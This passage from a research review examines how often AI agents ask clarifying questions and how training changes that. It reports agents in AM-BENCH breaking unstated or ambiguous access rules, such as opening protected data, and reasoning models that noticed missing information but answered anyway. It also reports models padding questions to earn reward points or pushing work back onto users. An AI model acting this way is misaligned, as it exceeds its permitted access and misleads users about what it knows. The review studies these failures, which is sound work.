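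Instead of deleting parts of the instructions, Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite each task as a particular person might put it. The 44 invented people included retirees, students and experts. Their requests could leave out requirements, describe them loosely or add new ones. The agent could ask up to five questions, and the language model answered in character. The table shows how often the agents asked about the rewritten requests and the original instructions:

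| Model | Information, rewritten | Information, original | Action, rewritten | Action, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 21.1% | 53.5% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 7.9% | 49.3% | 27.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 5.3% | 40.3% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 2.6% | 31.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 0% | 27.1% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 2.6% | 22.9% | 8.3% |
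| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 5.3% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |

On information tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked about more than 5% of the rewritten requests, even though people left out more on these tasks than on action tasks. GPT-6 Astra asked about the original requests almost as often as about the rewritten ones, so its higher rate doesn't show that it was responding to missing information. However, its 21.1% rate on the original requests represents only 8 of 38 requests.

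Agents asked much more on action tasks, but often to confirm something rather than to learn what the user meant. Some of the invented people wanted to review a draft before the agent sent or booked anything. The agents asked a question in 78% of those cases, and in 16% of cases where the person had simply told them to act. An agent that checks before sending an offer is following instructions, and may not need more information about what the offer should contain.

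Of the 609 questions that the nine models asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were about no requirement at all. Many of the questions about stated requirements may have been confirmations that the user wanted. But the models that asked the most questions were not the best at asking about omissions. Only 15% of GPT-6 Astra's 158 questions (about 24) concerned an omission, compared with about 27 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 65.

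### Whether more questions would have helped

Li and colleagues tested this by rerunning GPT-6 Astra and requiring it to ask at least one question before acting. On the rewritten requests, the average share of requirements it met fell only slightly, from 43.4% to 42.1%. On action tasks with the original instructions, its success rate fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, a drop of four tasks.

One reason is that most failures didn't come from missing information. Li and colleagues looked at the runs in which a model scored lower than it had on the original instructions. In 60% of them, the agent tried to meet a requirement the user had stated and got it wrong. In 17%, the agent lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned.

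The simulated user also made questions less useful than they might be with a person who knows what they want. It added details missing from the task in 78% of its answers and contradicted the task in 9%. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant, and the simulated users replied 2025 or 2026. The website had data only for 2024, so all four runs failed, while a run with the original instructions and no question succeeded. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiment, by contrast, the simulated user could leak part of the expected answer, which can make questions look more useful than they would be with a real person.

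### How instructions change asking

How often agents ask depends heavily on what they are told about the user. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the same user in 300 attempts at the tool-use tasks. It asked 186 questions with the ordinary instructions, 266 when told that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was busy and should be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure. The 80 extra questions for the waiting user raised the average score by only about two percentage points, while asking less for the busy user lowered it by nearly seven.

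The model also asked more often when it needed the information. It averaged about one question per attempt when the user was waiting and the missing information was essential, but only 0.22 when the user was busy and the model could work out what was missing.

A better test of whether agents ask selectively also includes complete tasks. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) did this in *Ambig-DS* with data-science tasks, in which an agent builds a model to make predictions from a dataset. In 51 tasks, they hid which quantity the agent should predict. For example, one task originally asked for a forecast of hourly bike rentals. They renamed the rental count "val_1," added a plausible false column called "val_2," and asked the agent to predict "value." In another 61 tasks, they left the quantity clear but removed the metric, the formula used to score the predictions.

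Before building anything, the agent could inspect the data and write one question, which another language model answered truthfully. Under an open prompt, the researchers said only that it could ask. Under a cautious prompt, they told it to ask only if it couldn't solve the task from the instructions and data, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. Each cell in the table gives the rate of asking on incomplete tasks, then on complete ones:

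| Model | Quantity hidden, open prompt | Quantity hidden, cautious prompt | Metric hidden, open prompt | Metric hidden, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98%, 51% | 94%, 0% | 100%, 33% | 70%, 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98%, 88% | 96%, 2% | 95%, 95% | 16%, 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94%, 65% | 33%, 4% | 100%, 87% | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100%, 98% | 51%, 8% | 79%, 87% | 0%, 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100%, 100% | 67%, 2% | 100%, 100% | 5%, 5% |

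Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents can't reliably tell when to ask. Results from the open prompt support this, because most of the models asked about nearly everything. Many of the unnecessary questions were about taste or were requests for modeling advice. But asking carried no penalty under that prompt, so the agents had little reason to ask less.

With the cautious prompt, the results depended on what was missing. Both Gemini models asked about almost all tasks with a hidden quantity and almost none of the complete ones, while GPT-5.4 stopped asking about most tasks of either kind. When the metric was missing, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always went ahead without asking. This may partly be a fair reading of the instructions, since an agent can still solve a prediction task by choosing a common metric, as a data scientist might. Hiding the metric also lowered the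 average score less, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 to 0.29 for hiding the quantity.

Stoisser and colleagues also ran the incomplete tasks without giving the agents a chance to ask. The agents predicted the wrong quantity in 39% to 63% of runs. In the bike-rental task, Gemini 3 Flash treated the two columns as two types of rider and added them together. Failing to notice the problem explains only some of these mistakes. When the quantity was hidden, Gemini 3 Flash mentioned the ambiguity in its reasoning or code in 64% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 30%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 2%. When the metric was hidden, none of the five models mentioned the ambiguity in any run.

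The paper calls the agents' choices silent because the agents invited the user to correct the assumption in at most 4% of final summaries. That is a little harsh, since when the quantity was hidden, Gemini 3 Flash named its choice in 75% of its summaries, GPT-5.4 in 65% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 56%. A user who read the summary could have spotted the mistake, but only after the work was finished.

### Gaps that agents seldom ask about

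How often agents ask depends heavily on what kind of information is missing. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a shared folder. One version is complete. In the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do) are either ambiguous or missing.

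Huang and colleagues ran five models, each in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model's context and manages its tools). They counted any explicit request to the user for information or permission as asking, but nobody replied to these requests. To estimate how much answers would have helped, they replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. Agents succeeded on 76.5% of the complete tasks.

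| Problem with the request | Runs that asked | Success observed | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0% | 3.2% |

The estimates are optimistic about each question, since they assume that the user supplies all the missing information and that the agent did no harm before asking. Even so, estimated success is far below 76.5%, because agents didn't ask in most runs. They asked in fewer than a third of runs even when the request didn't state a goal. Agents that didn't ask sometimes left the job unfinished rather than guessing. In the runs that Huang and colleagues examined most closely, which paired the model GLM-5.3 with the Codex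 harness, about half of the unfinished attempts without a stated goal contained no question.

Agents asked least about what they were allowed to do. When a rule was missing, they finished the task in 77.5% of runs and broke the rule every time, for example by opening protected data. The ambiguous rules are a fairer test, since it is hard to blame an agent for not asking about a rule that nobody mentioned. With ambiguous rules, agents asked in only 5.8% of runs and stayed within the intended limits in fewer than half. It is worrying that they rarely asked, because breaking such rules could do lasting harm. However, these tasks ran in isolated environments, and agents might be more careful with a real company's data.

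The choice of harness, the software around the model, affected the rate of asking more than the choice of model did. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. The averages for the five models ranged from 6.8% to 18.2%. For one DeepSeek model, the estimated gain from answers was 27 percentage points with NullClaw and less than half a point with the OpenClaw harness. The model's training was the same in both cases, so a low rate of asking in an agent product may come from the harness.

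### Comparing the model families

OpenAI's models often ask the most questions. GPT-5.2 asked the most in both tests that included it, and GPT-6 Astra asked the most on the web tasks. But GPT-5.4 asked much less than the Gemini models when the prompt discouraged unnecessary questions, and GPT-5.6 Luna asked the least of the five models that Huang and colleagues tested. Gemini models asked little on office and web tasks, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most selective model on data-science tasks. Claude models usually fell between the OpenAI and Gemini models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked on 79% of the office tasks in one test and 11% of the code repairs.

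The difference between chat and agent settings is larger than the difference between companies' models. As a chat assistant with no instructions about asking, GPT-5.4 asked about fewer than 11% of vague requests. As a data-science agent told it could ask one question, it asked about at least 94% of incomplete tasks. The requests were different, but an explicit way to ask seems to make models much more likely to do so. It doesn't ensure that they ask only when necessary, since they also asked many questions about complete tasks.

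None of these tests measures how often agents ask questions of the people who use them at work. No real users took part, and in most of the tests the researchers deliberately made the tasks incomplete. A model that asks in 80% of such attempts might ask far less often on a normal working day, when more requests are clear. Few of the tests also gave agents complete tasks. HiL-Bench, another benchmark that Gulati and colleagues mention, penalizes both asking too much and failing to ask when necessary.

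The tests also provide little evidence about where the behavior comes from, because they all used models that had finished training. GPT-5.2 may ask so often because OpenAI rewarded questions on agent tasks, because its earlier chat training encouraged them, or because it responds strongly to having a tool for asking. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after agentic fine-tuning in the same harness, or do controlled training runs that change only the reward.

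## How reinforcement learning on agent tasks changes asking

Agentic fine-tuning trains a model on multi-step tasks, usually with reinforcement learning that rewards it for completing them. This doesn't reliably stop a model from guessing. In controlled comparisons, rewarding models only for task success did little to improve how they handled vague requests, even when a simulated user was available to answer questions. The same models asked far more questions when researchers designed the training to show the value of asking or rewarded questions directly.

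### Why a user in the training environment matters

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, the training code compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, and attempts that score above the average become more likely.

Suppose a request has two readings and the model guesses the right one 60% of the time. If the environment contains no user, a question gets no reply and the model still has to guess. Asking can't improve its chances, and the wasted step may reduce them. If a simulated user replies, an attempt that includes a question might succeed 90% of the time. That attempt would usually beat the group's average, so GRPO would make asking more likely.

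This works only if the model sometimes asks. With five attempts per task, a model that asks 1% of the time produces a question in only about 5% of groups of five attempts, and it learns nothing about asking from the rest. If it asks 30% of the time, 83% of groups include a question.

For a question to help, the model also has to be able to use the answer. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that must guess a hidden value, either 0 or 1. Asking for the value raises the agent's accuracy from 50% to 100% if it uses the answer, but makes no difference if it ignores the answer. Questions can therefore become more useful during training as the model gets better at using answers, or less useful as it gets better at managing without them.

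Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, measured how much worse agents do on vague requests when they have no user to ask. The agents read a report of a software problem and had to find the functions that needed changing. Without a user, they had an F1 score of 64.5 on precise requests but only 44.1 on vague ones. An agent trained with a simulated user, and rewarded for good interaction as well as success, scored 56.3 on vague requests, recovering about 60% of the loss. Without this training, the model did no better when it could ask. The experiment doesn't show whether training without a user makes a model ask less once it has one.

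### The same model at different stages of training

In three studies, researchers trained copies of one model in different ways. Huang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one of their tests, the agent was supposed to ask first if an instruction was vague and go ahead if it was complete. In another, they removed information from each problem and checked whether the agent obtained all of it.

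Li and colleagues applied a training method they call CIGAsk to Qwen2.5-7B, using questions about financial tables. Sun and colleagues used a larger model, Seed-OSS-36B, on the software task and web research. Sun's group counted a session as good if the simulated user could easily answer every question, unless the agent gave a wrong answer to a vague request without asking.

| Study | Measure | Before training | After SFT | After RL for task success | After RL designed to teach asking |
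|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Right decision about whether to ask | 65.7% | 77.5% | 66.1% | 84.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | Obtained everything missing | 24.2% | 25.7% | 24.0% | 34.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Asked about ambiguous questions | 32.9% | 0% | 8.7% | 87.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Asked about clear questions | 41.0% | 0% | 3.5% | 26.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | Good sessions, software | 43.7% | not tested | 42.5% | 75.6% |
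| Sun and colleagues | Good sessions, web research | 37.6% | not tested | 39.6% | 47.7% |

### What CLEAT changed

Training Qwen3-4B on task success alone barely changed its decisions about asking. The gain was 0.3 points, far less than the variation between training runs. In models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of problems in which the agent obtained all the missing information also stayed within two points of its starting value. The same training method did raise Qwen3-4B's score on travel planning, from 26.7 to 42.3.

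Huang and colleagues deleted the modulus from one of these problems, which involved modular arithmetic. The model trained on task success assumed a value and solved the wrong problem. The CLEAT agent asked for the modulus, learned that it was 23, and found the right answer.

CLEAT also learns from task results, without a special reward for asking. Its improvement comes from a more direct comparison. The training usually runs the task five times from the same point in a conversation. In two runs the model continues freely, and in the other three it first asks the user a chosen question. The difference in average results is the value of that question. For example, if two flights are with the same airline but arrive at different times, asking when the user needs to arrive could settle the choice, while asking which airline they prefer has no value. The method also solves the problem of a model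 that never asks, because every comparison includes a question.

The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, the highest rate among the methods charted in the paper. It was right about whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. Because this overall figure is lower, the agent must have also asked about at least 16% of the complete instructions. A model that always asks would have an accuracy equal to the share of test instructions that are vague, so 84% is strong evidence of good judgment only if that share is well below 84%.

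The agent also used a small extra network, trained alongside the model, that predicted the value of each possible question and asked the best one whenever its predicted value was above zero. On travel planning, the model scored 59.5 without this network and 63.7 with it, so the model had learned a good deal itself. Huang and colleagues didn't run the same check on the vague instructions, so the 85.6% is a result for the model and the network together.

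SFT also improved the model's decisions, to 77.5%, but results varied a lot between runs. Examples of good behavior can therefore improve asking more than rewards for task success do.

### What CIGAsk changed

The results for CIGAsk look different, partly because the starting point is hard to define. With a prompt that let it choose between asking and answering, the untrained model asked about 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones. After SFT on about 1,300 conversations that included clarification, it stopped asking altogether. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, SFT on the same benchmark led a Qwen model of the same size to ask on 71% of ambiguous turns. This may be because that training made eight passes through its data, while Li and colleagues' was only a brief warm-up.

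Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers then raised the rate of asking from zero after SFT to 8.7% on ambiguous questions and 3.5% on clear ones. The untrained model had asked more often than this, so whether training on task success reduced asking depends on whether the baseline is the untrained model or the SFT model. Training didn't remove a useful skill, because the untrained model had asked more often when the question was clear than when it was ambiguous. The small increase after SFT also fits the earlier calculation about models that rarely ask.

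The full method also rewards the model when the user's reply is informative. It gives a bonus for asking about questions labeled as ambiguous and an equal penalty for not asking about them or for asking about clear ones. With only the bonus added, the model asked for clarification on 76% of ambiguous questions and 17% of clear ones. With only the reward for informative replies, those rates were 17% and 4%. Most of the increase therefore came from training with labels that identified the ambiguous questions, which developers usually don't have for real requests.

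Even the fully trained model asked many unnecessary questions. It asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. Because only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, roughly three in five of its clarifying questions were about clear ones. The same training worked much better on two other models. Gemma 2 9B asked for clarification on about 81% of ambiguous questions and 3% of clear ones, and Zephyr 7B on about 71% and 4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

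How often the model learned to ask also depended on which model played the user. With GPT-4o as the user, it learned to ask for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions. With a small Qwen model, it learned to ask on only 46%. Li and colleagues checked eight of the small model's replies and found that only one matched the user's intended meaning. In one case, the small model was asked which period the user meant and named the wrong one. Asking is less useful when the answers are unreliable, so training with such a user gives a model less incentive to ask.

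### Whether training on task success reduces asking

Sun and colleagues report that training only on task success gradually made their agent worse at interacting with users. The final figures barely support this for questions, since the share of good sessions fell by 1.25 points on the software task and rose by 2 on web research. This measure also combines the quality of the questions with whether the answer was right, so it can't show how often the agent asked. The agent's score for following users' preferences about the interaction, such as how many questions to ask, fell more, by about 12 points on the software task and 17 on web research.

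The full training also rewards the agent for following those preferences, gives a small bonus if all its questions are easy to answer, and penalizes harder ones. The agent went from asking questions on 50% of vague software requests to 100%, and from 51% to 85% on web research. It still asked about few of the precise requests.

When Sun and colleagues removed the bonus and penalties for questions, the agent asked more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or could answer only by doing extra work, such as inspecting code. So when a user is available and questions aren't penalized, a model may learn to hand over parts of its own job, which is a different failure from guessing.

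*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) also found more asking after reinforcement learning, in agents that act in a physical or simulated space. On unfamiliar tasks, these agents asked more questions than agents trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### Rewarding the questions themselves

Some training methods reward a good question regardless of whether the task succeeds. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to handle hotel, restaurant and train bookings. At each training step, the model wrote its reasoning and a clarifying question. It earned points for correct formatting and for the question's quality, which another AI model judged.

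| Training | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| None (instructions only) | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| SFT | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| DPO | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on question quality | 46.2% | 5.8 |

The conversations became shorter as well as more successful, so the questions probably saved users from correcting mistakes later. But Acikgoz and colleagues don't report how often any version asked questions, and they didn't train a version on task success alone, so we can't tell from the improvement what ordinary agent training would do.

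DPO worked almost as well as reinforcement learning, and the difference is well within the variation between tests. In each DPO pair, the preferred conversation succeeded and included a clarifying question, while the rejected one failed and had none. As in the earlier experiments with changed labels, what the training favored seems to have mattered more than the algorithm.

As Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge, the reward doesn't penalize unnecessary questions. A reply without a question also can't earn full marks for format. The model's written reasoning changed accordingly. Early in training, the model often decided that it had all the information it needed. Later it wrote that it should confirm the user's plans "to avoid any mix-ups," a reason that would justify a question about almost anything. The tests used the same collection of conversations as the training, so they can't show whether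 the model would ask sensibly elsewhere.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) explain why researchers might avoid rewarding task success directly. They wanted to train an 8-billion-parameter model to ask about incomplete reports of software problems. Scoring each set of questions by task success would have meant running a coding agent for up to 30 steps every time, which was too expensive. Even then, a success wouldn't have shown which question had helped.

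They used four scores that were easier to compute instead. A set of questions scored well if it didn't ask for facts already in the report, didn't rely on generic questions, asked for things the user could supply, and focused on the kinds of information that most often helped agents succeed. To find out which kinds helped most, they hid different details from 700 reports and compared the results. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure seemed most useful, though the ranking was uncertain.

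The trained model asked its questions before a separate coding agent started work. On 250 incomplete reports, the coding agent solved:

- 22.4% with no questions
- 24.2% with questions from the model after SFT, which asked 1.5 on average
- 36.8% with questions from the model after reinforcement learning, which asked 3.0
- 35.6% with questions from GPT-5, which asked 5.1
- 41.6% with the complete reports

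The trained model's questions recovered three-quarters of the success lost to missing information. It led GPT-5 by only three reports but asked far fewer questions. SFT had taught the model to ask questions, but they helped little, partly because it often asked about details already in the report.

Asking more questions explained only part of the improvement. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the score for whether users could answer, the model still asked 2.5 questions per report, but the coding agent solved only 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions hurt the agent's performance by cluttering its instructions. That may be right, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small to explain the whole drop.

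This study measures the quality of questions better than the decision to ask, because every report in the test was incomplete and the model's only job was to write questions. However, the model asked no questions about at least one report, for which GPT-5 had asked only unanswerable ones.

### Reasoning training without a user

Companies also use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, often on math and coding problems whose answers a program can check. These problems usually come with all the necessary information and no user to ask. The training may therefore teach a model that every problem has an answer it can find alone.

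The two reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested declined to answer less often than the chat models they came from. Letting them reason for longer generally made them decline even less, though it improved their answers to ordinary problems. But both models had learned by imitation, so they are poor evidence about reinforcement learning. In the Tülu models, the reinforcement learning stage reduced how often they declined to answer by only one or two points.

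In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared six newer pairs of reasoning and ordinary models on 1,000 problems, some of which lacked necessary information or had no definite answer. The reasoning models were much better at solving the answerable problems than at abstaining on the others, while the ordinary models were slightly better at abstaining. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute this to reasoning training. Part of the gap is expected, though, because reasoning training improves answers to solvable problems. The two models in a pair may also differ in other parts of their training.

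The reasoning models typically identified missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models could internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but did not report when a problem was unsolvable. In a separate experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

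Reinforcement learning can also reverse the effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models on problems of which about 60% were unanswerable. The reward favored correct decisions and penalized reasoning that continued after the model had worked out whether anything was missing. The models held back correctly 14.7% more often on average, and their reasoning became 44% shorter. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the usual choice of problems and rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself. However, holding back again includes replies such as "I don't know," so the models may not have asked more questions.

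### Asking out of habit

A model trained on tasks that usually need a clarifying question may learn to ask one whenever it sees that kind of task. Li and colleagues found some evidence against this. Their model asked for clarification on only 5.6% and 9.4% of the items in two sets of trivia and search questions it hadn't trained on. But some of the clarifying questions they describe as sensible weren't useful. One just added "Do you mean" to the start of the user's question about a gangster due for release from Alcatraz in November 1939.

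A model can also learn to ask questions without learning to use the replies. When Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the bonus for asking but without the reward for informative replies, it asked about as often as the fully trained version. The training would have looked successful if they had only counted questions, but the model's answers after asking were almost all wrong.

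Simulated users make both problems easy to miss, because they don't get tired and usually have a precise goal. In CLEAT, asking a question carries no penalty unless the test imposes one, such as a limit on turns. Sun and colleagues penalized hard questions, but they relied on the AI model playing the user to classify which questions were hard.

They also tested their agent with 33 people who had programming experience. Each participant began a session with a short message about a software problem, then worked with the trained agent, GPT-5 or the untrained model without knowing which it was. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the other two. Participants said the number of questions was about right in 79% of the trained agent's sessions, and often thought the other two asked too few.

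Participants' overall rating of the agent rose from 3.45 to 3.75 after training, close to GPT-5's 3.79. The share of problems it solved hardly changed, from 70% to 71%, while GPT-5 solved 85%. People therefore seem to have valued the questions even when they didn't lead to more solutions. But the agent also asked real users more high-effort questions than the other agents, although training penalized them. Some participants complained that its questions were excessive or generic, and that it went in circles when they couldn't supply the details it asked for.
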